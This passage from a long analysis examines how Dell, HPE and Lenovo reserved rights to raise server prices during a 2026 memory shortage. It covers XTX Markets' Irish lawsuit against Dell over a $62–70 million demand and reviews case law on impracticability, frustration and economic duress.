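Dell had a price-change clause before the shortage, but the version dated 13 November 2026 appears to go further. Under the American terms online in 2024, quoted prices "may change due to shortages in materials or resources", among other reasons. Dell's *OEM Terms of Sale* (2025), for companies that build Dell's machines into their own products, have a similar clause that refers to "industry-wide" shortages and adds tariffs as a reason.

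Both clauses concern *quoted* prices, and their effect on an accepted order is open to argument. A buyer could say that Dell may change a quote until the buyer accepts it, and that the price is fixed once the order is accepted. Dell could reply that the price in the order is still the quoted price, so it can change. The buyer's reading seems more natural, because the sentence appears in a passage about getting a quote and placing an order.

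According to 刘, the November 2026 version of Dell's terms expressly covers accepted orders. Dell may raise the price or cancel because of shortages, higher manufacturing costs, exchange rates or tariffs, and must give as much notice as circumstances allow.

That version is dated only nine days before the Financial Times published its report, which covered orders that were months old. A buyer is normally bound by the terms in force when it made its contract, so the November wording can't by itself justify those demands. Dell may have used the same wording earlier in the year, since 刘 gives the document's date but doesn't say when the clause first appeared.

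Dell's messages to customers also varied. In late 2025 it warned business customers that ordering for future delivery did not lock in the current price, according to TechRadar's *Dell reportedly preparing massive price hikes for commercial clients*. A few weeks later, the University of Colorado told its staff in *Dell Standard Configuration Price Increases* that Dell would raise prices on 1 January but honour current quotes and orders in progress. The university describes Dell as a strategic supplier, so its departments may have been treated better than a one-time buyer.

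Dell had also shortened the validity of its quotes to 14 days, then returned to 30 days in August. An unnamed source in CRN's *Dell Matches HPE’s 30-Day Price Quote Validity* said Dell could now predict component costs better and denied that Dell was reacting to HPE. Like HPE's change in June, this gave customers longer to decide but did not protect the price after they ordered.

Dell's customers had much weaker cancellation rights than HPE's. Dell's 2024 American terms made orders "cancellable only by Supplier" unless the quote or a schedule to the contract expressly allowed the customer to cancel. Its OEM terms let the customer cancel until Dell starts manufacturing, except for items such as special parts. That right would not have helped the buyers in the Financial Times report who received the demand when their equipment was almost ready.

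### Lenovo's terms

According to 刘, Lenovo has the right to adjust the price, even after charging the customer, if the cost of its products changes significantly.

CRN's *Top Lenovo Exec Urges Partners To Focus On Top-Selling Products* reports that Lenovo had begun to reprice some larger server deals by 2 February 2026. Wade McFarland, who manages the company's North American resellers, told them this in a letter of that date. If the deals included accepted orders, the practice is at least nine months older than the Financial Times report. The letter also limited server quotes to 14 days on Lenovo's internal bidding platform and 30 days on the one that resellers use, and warned that these periods might change.

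Lenovo tied the price of PCs and other devices to when they shipped. It told resellers to order by 28 February, but orders that met this deadline would still need a new price if they had not shipped by 31 March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo alerts partners to looming price hikes on consumer and server products*. A customer who ordered on time could therefore pay more because Lenovo shipped late. Ordering promptly only made an order "more likely to align with current pricing assumptions", according to the wording quoted in CRN's *Lenovo Warns Partners Of Device Price Changes In March Amid Memory Crunch*.

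In June, Lenovo applied a similar rule to its most popular device models. Orders that did not ship before the end of the month could be repriced or cancelled. CRN's *Lenovo Increases Prices For PCs, Laptops And Device Custom Builds* reports that Lenovo announced no price increase for servers at that time.

### Four hypothetical orders

Suppose a company orders ten GPU servers for $2 million. Shortly before shipment, the server maker asks for $2.5 million, citing component costs. The company's options depend on the terms it signed, although the law in some countries limits clauses that let a seller raise the price.

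#### Standard terms only

A buyer with only the maker's published terms is in the weakest position. It probably can't dispute the maker's right to raise the price, and whether it can get out of the contract depends on which maker it bought from.

| Terms | When the maker may raise the price | When the buyer may cancel |
|---|---|---|
| HPE, February 2026 | Until shipment | Until shipment |
| HPE, orders under $1 million since August 2026 | Not after confirming the order | No change announced |
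| Dell, OEM customers, June 2025 | Quoted prices may change; accepted orders not mentioned | Until manufacturing starts, with exceptions |
| Dell, November 2026 | Until shipment | 刘 mentions no such right |
| Lenovo, published terms | Even after charging the customer | 刘 mentions no such right |

The buyer can still dispute the amount. Dell's terms list the permitted reasons, and Lenovo's require a significant change in cost, so the buyer can ask which costs rose and by how much. If the buyer ordered in the third quarter of 2026 and memory was a tenth of the cost, the rise in average contract prices for memory would explain an increase of only 1 or 2%, or $20,000 to $40,000 on this order if the price rose in proportion. The maker would need other reasons for most of the $500,000. But a term that lets the maker raise the price when costs rise doesn't necessarily limit the increase to the extra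 cost.

#### A master agreement with no clause on price changes

Large customers often sign a master agreement, which sets the general terms for all their later orders from a supplier. All the terms discussed here let such an agreement override them, but they do so in different ways, which matters if the agreement doesn't cover price changes.

Under Dell's 2024 terms, the separate agreement *governs* the purchase, so it replaces the standard terms for the products it covers. Dell then loses its right under the standard terms to change prices, unless the agreement or the order brings those terms back in. A single line on a quote that refers to the standard terms might be enough to start a dispute over whether they apply.

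As 刘 describes Lenovo's terms, the separate agreement takes priority where it *conflicts* with them. If that agreement has no clause on price changes, Lenovo can argue that there is no conflict and that it can still adjust the price. The buyer could reasonably answer that a right to change the price does conflict with an order that states a price, placed under a signed agreement that doesn't provide for price changes. The buyer wouldn't need this argument if the agreement included a sentence ruling out price changes.

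A master agreement also doesn't stop the maker from quoting higher prices or making its quotes expire sooner. The German university BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg buys through a framework agreement with Dell, and in 2026 it told its staff that Dell's electronic quotes were now valid for only 14 days (BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Important information regarding hardware purchases via the Dell framework agreement*).

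#### An indicative price

If the contract calls the $2 million price indicative, the buyer can't complain merely because the final price is higher. Its best defence is that it never promised to buy at whatever price the maker chose. If the two sides agreed only that the maker would confirm a price later, the buyer can reject the $2.5 million price and look for another supplier. If the buyer committed to buy at whatever the price is on the day of delivery, it bears the whole risk of an increase.

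Many contracts will fall between these two, committing the buyer to purchase and roughly describing how the price may change. A buyer with such a contract should check whether it specifies which costs can change the price, and what happens to the deposit if the buyer withdraws. The Financial Times's source seems to have meant contracts like these.

#### An express fixed price

A fixed price gives the buyer the strongest claim, provided it is in a document that binds the seller. Dell's 2024 US terms excluded any general terms that the customer attached to its own paperwork. An individual order could override Dell's terms if it stated that the parties wished to deviate from them and both parties expressly accepted this. A buyer that types "fixed price" on its purchase order and gets no reply may therefore have little protection. It needs Dell's signature on a document that fixes the price and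 preferably names the clause it replaces. XTX Markets says it paid extra for price certainty.

The right to cancel can undo a fixed price. Suppose the buyer has removed Dell's right to raise the price but kept the rest of the November 2026 terms. Dell could then cancel because of a shortage and offer the same servers again at $2.5 million. The buyer might have a good argument that this defeats the purpose of the fixed price, but it would not have the servers during the dispute.

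Limits on liability weaken the buyer's position further. Dell's Indian terms of 2024 exclude liability for the cost of buying substitute products and cap liability at what the customer paid for the product in question during the previous 12 months. If the company in this example had paid nothing yet and Dell wrongly refused to deliver, the cap, read literally, would be zero. A court might not enforce it.

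### The case for repricing and the case against it

Server makers can't lock in memory prices months ahead unless a supplier agrees, and a sharp rise can easily wipe out the profit on an order. A server that sells for $100,000 and costs $92,000 to build, half of that for memory, earns the maker $8,000. If memory prices rise by 20% before the maker buys the memory, the cost goes up by $9,200 and the maker loses $1,200. HPE expected memory and flash storage to take up a growing share of a traditional server's component cost, according to the technology news site The Stack. Even Pat O'Dell, a reseller who worried that the February terms would scare off customers, accepted that HPE had to avoid selling at a loss.

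A maker that has to promise a price will charge more to cover the risk that its costs rise. In early 2026, when DRAM prices were almost doubling in a quarter, a fixed price that protected the maker might have been so high that many customers would have preferred a lower price that could rise later.

Buyers answer that they carry a risk they can't control or limit. The server maker decides when to buy memory, knows how much it has in stock and negotiates with the suppliers, and the customer sees none of this. If the maker can pass on every increase, it also has less reason to buy early or bargain hard. A finance director can't easily approve a budget when the final price isn't known until the day of shipment. Bob Venero, who runs the Florida reseller Future Tech Enterprise, told CRN that under HPE's terms the quoted price "is not real". He thought suppliers, resellers and customers should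 share the extra cost.

HPE's reversal in August partly supports the buyers, because HPE decided it could carry the risk on orders below $1 million even though memory was still getting more expensive. But the risk was much smaller by then. If memory is half of a server's cost, a quarterly rise of 90–95% in memory prices adds 45–48% to the total, while a rise of 13–18% adds 6.5–9%. Small orders probably also ship sooner, so HPE carries the risk for less time.

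Large orders can take a year or more, but here too the risk looks smaller than it was. TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 imply a total rise in memory prices of 8 to 31% between the fourth quarter of 2026 and the fourth quarter of 2027. That would add 4 to 15% to the cost of a server if memory is half of its cost, and 1 to 3% to the cost of a GPU server if memory is 10%. These forecasts don't support an unlimited right to raise the price of a GPU server because of conventional memory. The best argument for keeping that right is that TrendForce's forecasts were far too low in late 2025.

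### Contract terms that limit the risk

Between a fixed price and an unlimited right to change it, there are several ways to divide the risk.

#### A price index

The two sides can agree in advance how the server's price will follow the price of memory. The formula for a server's cost also works as a contract term:

final price = agreed price × (1 + *s*(*m* − 1)).

The contract sets *s*, memory's share of the price. An outside index determines *m*, the price of memory when the maker buys it divided by the price at signing. For the $2 million order with *s* at 10%, a 50% rise in memory prices would add 5%, or $100,000. Memory would have to rise to 3.5 times its price at signing to add the $500,000 in the example. If memory gets cheaper, the customer pays less.

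A price index may not match what the server maker paid for memory. When spot prices are far above contract prices, as they were in July 2026, a maker that buys on the spot market and bills by a contract index would lose money. A customer billed by a spot index could pay for increases that the maker never paid. The date of the index reading matters just as much. If the maker bought the memory in March and shipped the server in September, a customer billed at the September index would pay for six months of increases that the maker avoided. The parties could avoid both problems by using the maker's actual invoices, checked by an independent auditor, but server makers may not want even an auditor to see what they pay for memory.

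#### A cap

A 10% cap would limit the increase on the $2 million order to $200,000. The contract also has to specify what happens if costs rise further. If the maker must still deliver, the cap protects the buyer fully. If the maker may cancel, the buyer risks losing the machines when replacements are most expensive. A compromise is to give only the buyer the choice, once the increase exceeds the cap, of paying it in full or cancelling with a refund.

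Server makers will charge for a price cap, but some can offer one for less than others. A maker whose long-term agreement limits what it pays for memory knows roughly how high its memory costs can go, and could give its customers a similar limit.

#### Early purchase of memory

The maker can also buy the memory as soon as the customer signs, with the customer's money. For the $2 million order, the memory might cost $200,000. If DRAM prices then rise by 12.5% in each of the next two quarters, the same modules would cost about $253,000. Borrowing $200,000 for six months at 8% a year costs $8,000, so the customer would save about $45,000, but it would lose money if prices fell.

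The contract needs to state that this payment fixes the price of the memory, since under Lenovo's terms a payment doesn't necessarily do that. It should also state who owns the modules while they are in the maker's warehouse, in case the maker becomes insolvent. Early purchase protects the customer only against price increases on what it has bought, so GPUs and circuit boards can still get more expensive.

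#### Deliveries in stages

A customer that doesn't need all its servers at once can divide the order and agree a firm price for each batch shortly before it ships. The maker then promises each price for a shorter time and needs less protection against rising memory prices, though memory itself gets no cheaper. If the price of the third batch is too high, the customer can decline it. A trading firm that wants one large cluster may have limited use for half the machines, and the maker will know this when it prices the later batches.

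#### Deadlines for increases and cancellation

The contract can require the server maker to announce any price increase a set number of days before shipment and hold the price after that. Three months' notice, for example, would give the buyer time to look for other suppliers or order less memory, which it could not do if it learned of the increase the day before delivery.

A similar deadline can apply to cancellation. In February 2026 Cisco, which also sells servers, gave itself the right to change prices between order and shipment, but its new right to cancel server orders ends 45 days before shipment, according to IT Channel Oxygen. Under HPE's February terms, a customer could lose its order as late as the last day before shipment.

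## XTX Markets against Dell

XTX Markets, a British trading firm, is suing Dell in Ireland over an order worth about $549 million. XTX says it paid about $5 million extra for a fixed price. Dell still asked for another $62 million to $70 million. Most of what is publicly known about the case comes from one day in court, 15 June 2026.

### The order and the data centre

XTX trades about $250 billion a day by algorithm, according to Finance Magnates, a news site for the trading industry. It used to keep its computers in data centres across Europe. Its chief technology officer, Joshua Leahy, said its need for computing had "outgrown available leasing options", so it planned its own €1 billion, five-building site in Kajaani, northern Finland. The first building has 15,000 square metres of space, three data halls and 22.5 megawatts of power for computers.

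In November 2025 XTX's subsidiary XTX Finland agreed to buy 1,680 servers from Dell Products Unlimited Company in Dublin. They are reportedly Nvidia GPU servers for the Kajaani site. Each cost about $327,000, nearly twice IDC's average for a GPU server in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests large machines, probably with eight GPUs. A server with eight of Nvidia's recent GPUs can draw 10 to 14 kilowatts at full load, so 1,680 of them would need 17 to 24 megawatts. On that estimate, the order would use most or all of the first building's capacity.

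ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026), published on 26 November, reports that XTX had opened the first building of its data centre in Finland and moved its existing computers and storage there, transferring 717 petabytes of data in six weeks. XTX had invested more than €400 million, mostly with Finnish companies, and planned to open a second building in 2027 and a third a year later. It will therefore need more servers soon, from Dell or another supplier.

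### From the agreement to the demand

Both companies had reason to think about memory prices when they made the deal. TrendForce had just raised its price forecast for the quarter, and late in the year Dell warned business customers that orders for future delivery might cost more. According to the Irish Examiner's *Dell sued over $70m price increase for data centre servers*, XTX says it agreed to pay $5 million above the quoted price to avoid later increases.

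Delivery then slipped by two months. Dell later told XTX that components had become more expensive and that XTX would have to pay the additional $62 million to $70 million. Dell also suggested that it might seek further increases under the agreement. The press reports don't give the original delivery date or the date of the demand, but Dell must have made the demand between November 2025 and mid-June 2026, when DRAM prices were rising fastest.

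The delay could account for part of the extra cost. At the rate TrendForce forecast for the first quarter of 2026, memory contract prices would rise by about 55% in two months, and at the second-quarter rate by 36 to 39%. If Dell had planned to buy the memory shortly before assembly and the delay postponed that purchase, XTX could argue that Dell should bear the additional increase. If the delay had another cause and Dell already had the memory, the delay would not have changed what Dell paid for it. The press reports do not explain why delivery slipped or mention XTX making this argument.

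It is also unclear whether Dell threatened to withhold the servers. Yicai reported on 23 November, citing Chinese state television's account of a Financial Times report, that XTX had to pay more if it wanted the equipment on time. The Irish Examiner reports that Dell said it was not in a position to deliver on the terms it had thought valid when the agreement was signed. In court, XTX's barrister Paul Gallagher said the servers were "now going to be delivered", which suggests that delivery had been in doubt. These accounts do not include a statement by Dell that it would withhold the servers, but XTX could reasonably have understood that it would not get them on time at the old price.

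### What the amounts mean

XTX paid about $3,000 per server, or 0.9% of the price, for price certainty. Dell's demand is 12 to 14 times as large, at between $37,000 and $42,000 per server. The low and high ends of the demand differ by $8 million in total, which is more than XTX paid for price certainty on the whole order.

It is unclear from the accounts of the case whether the $549 million includes the $5 million. The Irish Examiner gives $549 million as the agreed price and says XTX went $5 million above the quoted price, so the original quote may have been $544 million. Yicai describes a fixed price of $549 million and a further $5 million to lock it in, which would make the total $554 million. ICTjournal's account is closer to Yicai's. The Irish Examiner was reporting on the hearing, while the other two relay the Financial Times's reading of the court documents, and neither version is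 clearly more reliable.

| | $5 million included | $5 million on top |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted price | $544 million | $549 million |
| Total before Dell's demand | $549 million | $554 million |
| Total per server | $326,800 | $329,800 |
| Demand as a share of that total | 11.3 to 12.8% | 11.2 to 12.6% |
| Total if XTX pays the demand | $611 to 619 million | $616 to 624 million |

The difference hardly affects the percentages. It could matter more to the legal argument, because a separate $5 million charge for price protection would be easier to cite than a slightly higher price for each server.

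Higher memory prices alone could explain a demand of this size. If Dell bought the memory in the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce's rates imply that it cost 3.0 to 3.2 times as much as in the fourth quarter of 2025. An increase of $62 million to $70 million would then mean that memory originally accounted for $28 million to $35 million, or 5 to 6%, of the agreed price. That is close to the share that explains the general rise in GPU server prices. If Dell bought the memory a quarter earlier, when prices had only about doubled, the share would have to be 12 to 14%. Both shares are believable for a GPU server, and higher flash storage prices would reduce the memory share needed to explain the increase.

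These calculations make Dell's explanation plausible, but they don't show what Dell paid for memory. It may have paid less if it had memory in stock or a price limit, or more if it bought on the spot market.

### What the extra $5 million bought

XTX argues that the price was fixed and that the extra payment was for protection against this kind of increase. XTX director Cameron Scott Hill said in a sworn statement that XTX was shocked when Dell asked for more after agreeing to that payment.

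Dell disputes XTX's claims. It said it would not accept a loss of tens of millions of dollars, as The Irish Times' *Dell sued by Finnish company over $70m price increase* (2026) also reports. According to Hill, Dell said it was "embarrassed" by the situation. Dell added that other customers facing price increases had tried other suppliers, then come back and accepted its new price.

These statements are mostly commercial reasons for raising the price. A seller can lose money on a fixed price and still owe the goods, because fixing the price is meant to put that risk on the seller. What other customers accepted doesn't determine what XTX's contract means, unless they had the same terms and their conduct helps to explain them. Dell's remark about further increases "under the agreement" is more relevant, because it may mean that Dell believes a clause in the contract allows it to raise the price.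 But the phrase is the newspaper's and could just refer to the order.

Dell's legal defence may well be stronger than these remarks. The Irish Examiner was reporting on XTX's application to fast-track the case, and the "responses" it attributes to Dell were probably made to XTX before the lawsuit. Defendants normally file their full defence after such an application.

The contract itself is not public, and the press reports quote none of its clauses. Several versions of the protection would fit what is known:

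- **Full protection until delivery.** Dell promised not to raise the price for any reason. This is XTX's position, and on this reading Dell owes the servers at the agreed price.
- **Protection until a certain date.** Dell promised to hold the price until the planned delivery date, for example. The two-month delay would then have ended the protection, and XTX would answer that Dell can't use its own delay to escape a promise. That answer would be weaker if the contract called the delivery date an estimate.
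- **Protection against certain costs.** The $5 million covered increases in some components, or in Dell's general prices, but left Dell free to pass on other costs.
- **Protection up to a certain amount.** Dell agreed to absorb a limited increase, and anything above that was still XTX's risk.

Dell could argue that the small payment supports one of the narrower versions, because a buyer would be unlikely to get unlimited protection on a $549 million order for less than 1% of the price. But the price of protection depends on the increase people expect when they agree on it, and in November 2025 they expected a much smaller increase than the one that followed. If the original memory bill was $28 million to $35 million, the 18–23% rise that TrendForce was then forecasting for the quarter would have added $5 million to $8 million. So $5 million may have looked like a reasonable price for full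 protection, although nobody has reported how the companies arrived at it.

Dell would break even on such a promise if it lost $62 million to $70 million on one contract in every 12 to 14 and nothing on the others. Insurers can work this way because most of their customers don't have a loss in the same year, but a rise in memory prices affects every fixed-price order at once. A server maker that sold this protection to many customers in late 2025 would have had to absorb higher costs on nearly all of their orders a few months later, unless it had secured the memory in advance. Dell would therefore have reason to regret the promise, but XTX says it paid Dell to take that risk.

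Dell's comment about losing money also leaves the size of the price increase open to dispute. If Dell expected a 5% profit on the order, or about $27 million, and its costs then rose by the full $62 million to $70 million, it would lose $35 million to $43 million at the original price, which fits "tens of millions". Raising the price by that amount would let Dell break even, and the rest of the increase it demanded would restore its original profit. Dell may be entitled to the full increase if the contract lets it pass on higher costs. If it argues only that it can't be expected to deliver at a loss, it has less reason to claim the part that restores its profit.

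Some customers went elsewhere and came back, which suggests that Dell's new prices were competitive. If the market price of machines like these had risen by the 20 to 30% that the Financial Times's source estimated for Nvidia GPU servers, replacing the order would have cost XTX an extra $110 million to $165 million, well above the increase Dell wanted. This is only a rough guide, because the source was speaking months later. But even a buyer with a good legal claim to the original price may not have been able to find a cheaper supplier.

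### The $70 million in escrow

XTX and Dell found a way to continue delivery without settling the dispute. XTX put about $70 million into escrow, where a third party holds it until the dispute ends. XTX can receive the servers without accepting the higher price, and the money is available to Dell if it wins.

If the court decides XTX owed nothing more, the $70 million should go back to XTX. If it decides Dell was entitled to $62 million, Dell should receive that amount and XTX the remaining $8 million. An escrow agreement normally specifies who can release the money and when, and who gets the interest, but the terms of this one are not public. The $70 million equals the top of Dell's original range, so the fund may be too small if Dell increases the price further, as it has suggested.

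Paying was much safer for XTX than refusing. If XTX had refused and Dell had kept the servers, XTX would have needed to buy others at the market price and sue for the difference, or wait for a ruling with much of its new building empty. It could also have tried to claim the trading profits it lost for lack of computers, but those would be hard to prove, and a limit on liability in the contract might exclude them. Because the machines were delivered, the dispute is about a known sum of money.

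Paying Dell directly would also have brought the servers to Finland, but XTX would then have had to get the money back from Dell. Dell might have argued that XTX had agreed to the new price by paying it, especially if XTX had not objected clearly at the time.

Keeping $70 million in escrow for six months would cost XTX $1.75 million at an interest rate of 5%, if the account pays no interest. Gallagher told the court that XTX was anxious to get the money as soon as possible. But XTX can afford to wait. One of its British subsidiaries, XTX Markets Technologies, made a net profit of £826.9 million in 2023, according to Finance Magnates, and the money in escrow is less than a tenth of that. A compute rental firm that had borrowed to buy its servers might be unable to set aside another 13% of the price while a court considers the case.

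Escrow also requires the seller's cooperation. Dell had to agree to ship the servers before it could collect the disputed amount, and it might not agree to that for a smaller customer. Dell had $549 million of revenue at stake with XTX, which was planning four more buildings.

### The case in the Commercial Court

The Commercial Court is a division of Ireland's High Court for large business disputes, generally those worth at least €1 million. Its judges set deadlines for each stage of a case, such as filing written arguments and exchanging documents. A company must apply to use the court, and Hill's affidavit was part of XTX's application.

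Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy admitted the case on 15 June with the consent of both sides. Dell consented only to the faster procedure. The judge approved directions for the next steps and adjourned the case to December 2026.

The December date may not be for the trial. 刘 writes that the court had scheduled the case to be heard in December, but the Irish Examiner reports only that the judge adjourned it until then. Judges also adjourn cases to check whether the parties have met their deadlines and to set later dates. If that was the purpose here, the trial could still be months away, and the judge may need more time after it to write the decision. The court had not given a final ruling when 刘 published on 24 November.

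### What a ruling could settle

If the case reached judgment, the court would decide who gets the money in escrow. Unless it ruled on a narrower point, it would also decide whether the $5 million bought protection against the price increase Dell demanded. In Ireland, the losing side usually pays much of the winner's legal costs. The loser could appeal.

How much an XTX win would help other buyers depends on the judge's reasoning. If XTX wins because its contract clearly fixes the price, buyers with similar wording could cite the ruling when a server maker asks for more. The ruling would do little for buyers whose contracts call the price "indicative". It also wouldn't help much against standard terms that expressly allow increases until shipment, unless the judge found limits on how a seller may use such a clause.

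If Dell wins, the judge might find that a clause in this contract allowed the increase, which would matter mainly to buyers with the same clause. *Hardware component prices soar* (2026), a note on the memory shortage by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that manufacturers and suppliers check their existing contracts for price adjustment clauses, ways to renegotiate fees, and hardship clauses, which typically require the parties to renegotiate if the contract becomes much more costly to perform. If the XTX agreement contains any of these, XTX would have to show that its $5 million payment overrode it.

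A ruling that higher memory costs released Dell from a truly fixed price would weaken every fixed-price contract in the industry. Dell's reported remarks about unacceptable losses suggest that argument, but Dell may not be making it in court.

The case could also reveal facts that server makers normally keep private. If the contract allows Dell to pass on higher costs, the judge may need to know when Dell bought the memory for these 1,680 servers, what it paid and how much it already had in stock. XTX could request those records when the parties exchange documents. The records would show whether $62 million to $70 million matched the actual increase in Dell's costs, though the parties might ask the judge to keep the commercial details confidential.

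Other parts of the case are specific to this order, including the $5 million payment, the two-month delay and whatever the companies wrote to each other before signing. A decision in Dublin also would not bind courts in New York or London, which would apply the law governing each contract. The parties may also settle first. They could divide the $70 million privately, perhaps with better terms for the servers XTX needs in 2027, and other buyers would not learn what the $5 million had bought.

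## How courts have treated sellers who demanded more than the agreed price

Courts have rarely accepted higher costs as an excuse for a seller not to deliver at the fixed price it promised. They have sometimes let buyers who accepted a price increase under pressure undo it and get the extra money back, but a buyer can lose that right by waiting too long.

### When higher costs excuse a seller

Most American states have adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that includes rules for the sale of goods. Section 2-615, as published in the New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, allows a seller to deliver late, or not at all, if an event that both sides had assumed would not happen has made performance "impracticable". Lawyers call this defence commercial impracticability. A seller cannot use it if they took on a greater obligation, for example by promising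 to deliver whatever happened.

Walt's *Expectations, Loss Distribution and Commercial Impracticability* points out that the section does not define "impracticable" or "basic assumption", its term for what both sides took for granted. But the official comment, which the D.C. Code reprints, is fairly clear about prices. A rise in cost does not excuse the seller unless it comes from an unforeseen event that changes the essential nature of the performance. Nor does a rise in the market price, because that is "exactly the type of business risk" that fixed-price contracts are meant to cover.

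Under the comment, a seller may still have an excuse if a war, an embargo, a crop failure or the unforeseen shutdown of a major source causes a severe shortage that sharply raises its costs or cuts off its supplies. A server maker would presumably argue that the DRAM shortage qualifies. But the shortage's main causes, high demand and the switch to HBM, look more like ordinary market forces than like an embargo.

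The date of the contract could also defeat the argument. Under the comment, a seller has no excuse if the risk was already visible enough at signing to count as part of the bargain. A server maker that fixed a price in November 2025, when memory prices were already rising, would struggle to argue that the increase was unexpected, though it could argue that nobody expected one so large. It would also need to show that it had done what it could to secure its supply, which would be difficult if it had accepted fixed-price orders and then put off buying the memory.

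Even a seller with a valid excuse must deliver what it can and share it fairly among its customers. Under the comment, if prices have risen and there is doubt about who should get the goods, the seller should favour customers with contracts and divide the supply evenly among them "regardless of price". A server maker therefore couldn't rely on the shortage to cancel an old order and sell the same machines to someone offering 45% more.

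#### The Westinghouse uranium litigation

The best-known test of this defence involved a much larger price rise than any that server makers have reported. In the 1960s and early 1970s Westinghouse sold nuclear reactors to American utilities and promised to supply uranium for them. Its contract with one Florida utility set a fixed price for uranium for the first ten years of operation, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Florida Power & Light Company v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1987). The promise helped sell reactors and looked cheap because uranium had cost about $6 to $8 a pound for over a decade.

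At first Westinghouse bought uranium at fixed prices to match what it had promised. It stopped in 1972, according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 9*, and had to rely on the market for the rest. The market price reached $26 a pound by September 1975 and later passed $40. *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems* compares a market price of $40 with an average of $9.50 in the utilities' contracts. On 65 million pounds, that difference of $30.50 comes to about $2 billion, which was also the estimated cost to Westinghouse of keeping its promises over two decades.

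On 8 September 1975 Westinghouse told its customers that it would not deliver all the uranium it owed them. It relied on section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, blaming the Arab oil embargo and the policies of foreign uranium-producing countries. It had enough uranium for only 19% of its commitments and declined to buy more at market prices, according to the law review article *UCC Section 2-615*.

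The utilities sued, and a panel of federal judges sent most of the cases to Judge Robert Merhige in Virginia. Some parties objected that the contracts were too different to handle together. In *In re Westinghouse Electric Corp*, the panel answered that the defence depended partly on the supply and cost of uranium, an issue common to every case. If several buyers sued one server maker over fixed prices, they could share evidence about the memory market even if their contracts differed.

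In February 1976 Westinghouse agreed to distribute the 14.9 million pounds of uranium it had in stock or on order at the original contract prices, which left it about 60 million pounds short. In October 1978 Judge Merhige ruled that Westinghouse "did not meet its burden" of proving that it had an excuse. But he added that the utilities were not entitled to anything near the full amount they wanted, and he told both sides to settle. *An Empirical Case Study of Informal Alternative Dispute Resolution* (Bacigal, 1988) describes how Merhige used this qualified ruling to push them towards a deal and hosted cocktail parties at his home for the negotiators.

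By January 1980 Westinghouse had settled, or was close to settling, 15 of the 17 lawsuits, which covered slightly more than 85% of the disputed uranium, the Richmond Times-Dispatch reported. The utilities received a mix of cash, uranium, equipment and services, which they usually valued more highly than Westinghouse did. The Tennessee Valley Authority said its settlement was worth $130 million, while Westinghouse put the cost at $36 million. Virginia Electric and Power valued its settlement at more than $380 million, which it said was as much as the original contracts were worth. Westinghouse put that cost at about $202 million. The company lost $74 million in 1979, mostly because of the settlements, after a $243 million profit in 1978.

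Westinghouse also sued 29 uranium producers for price fixing in 1976, and by April 1981 it had won over $100 million in settlements, according to Multinational Monitor (1981). An illegal cartel may therefore have caused part of the rise in uranium prices. That would be a better excuse than strong demand, but Westinghouse still failed to convince Merhige.

The ruling hurts a server maker with a truly fixed price. The judge rejected the seller's excuse even though uranium was the product itself and its market price was more than four times the average contract price. Memory is only one part of a server, and the largest reported demand was for a 45% increase. But the utilities waited years for their settlements, and the judge also thought they were asking for too much. Because most of the cases then settled, they give little guidance on how far a price must rise before a court excuses the seller.

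#### Smaller cost increases

American courts have also rejected the defence when costs rose by amounts closer to those in the server market. In *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City Sch. Dist.* (1974), a dairy asked the New York Supreme Court to release it from a contract to supply milk to schools after its costs rose 23% in six months. The court refused, following earlier decisions that economic hardship alone is no excuse.

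Quimbee's *Louisiana Power & Light Company v. Allegheny Ludlum Industries, Inc* describes a dispute over tubing for a nuclear power plant. The seller asked for more money after its material and labour costs had risen by 38%. A manager at the seller's plant said that delivering at the agreed price would reduce that plant's planned profit for the year. The utility refused to renegotiate, bought the tubing elsewhere and sued. The court rejected the seller's claim of impracticability. A lower profit would also be a weak excuse for a server maker that could still make money at the agreed price.

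According to Walt, courts had rarely excused sellers under section 2-615 by 1990, and had never done so when the market price was above the contract price. A server maker whose old orders are now priced below the market is in that position.

#### Frustration in English and Irish law

English and Irish law are stricter still because they have no general defence of commercial impracticability. A seller would have to rely on frustration, which ends a contract if a later event that is neither side's fault makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed.

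The leading English case on higher costs is *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956). A builder agreed to build 78 houses in eight months for about £92,000. A shortage of workers stretched the job to 22 months and added more than £17,000 to the cost. The House of Lords held that the contract still applied, because the builder had done the job it promised, only more slowly and at greater expense. The Irish Supreme Court took a similar approach to frustration in *Neville v Guardian Builders* in the 1990s. By the same reasoning, a server maker that has to use very expensive memory is still doing the job it promised.

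Frustration would release both sides from the contract, but it wouldn't entitle a server maker to a higher price under it. An offer to deliver the machines for 12% more also suggests that the maker can deliver them.

### When a buyer can get its money back

A buyer that has agreed to a higher price can rely on the original contract only if it shows that the new agreement isn't binding. The classic English example is a shipbuilding case, *North Ocean Shipping Co. Ltd. v. Hyundai Construction Co. Ltd* (1979), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports.

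In April 1972 Hyundai agreed to build an oil tanker, the *Atlantic Baron*, for a price in US dollars, payable in five instalments. The United States then devalued the dollar by 10%, and Hyundai asked for 10% more. The owners refused at first, and Hyundai threatened to end the contract. They paid because they had already arranged a valuable charter, a contract to hire out the ship. They brought their claim eight months after delivery, according to a summary for law students, *North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai Construction (The Atlantic Baron)*.

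#### What the yard gave in return

The owners first argued that they had received nothing for the extra 10%. Under English law, a promise is normally binding only if the other side gives something in exchange, called consideration. The yard already owed the owners a ship at the old price, so its promise to finish the ship gave them nothing new.

But Hyundai had also increased a letter of credit, a bank's promise to repay the owners' instalments if the yard failed to deliver. The judge, Mr Justice Mocatta, held that this extra security was enough in return for the price increase and didn't have to be worth as much.

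A server maker could probably meet this requirement easily, for example by adding a year of support or promising a firm delivery date. Under *Williams v Roffey Bros* (Court of Appeal, 1989), a practical benefit to the buyer can also be enough, provided the seller didn't obtain the buyer's promise to pay more by duress. Getting servers on time in a shortage might count as such a benefit.

#### Pressure and delay

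The owners also argued economic duress, meaning that the yard had forced them to agree by illegitimate financial pressure. Mocatta accepted this because the yard had no right to more money and had threatened to break its contract unless the owners paid. The duress made the new agreement voidable, so the owners could have had it set aside.

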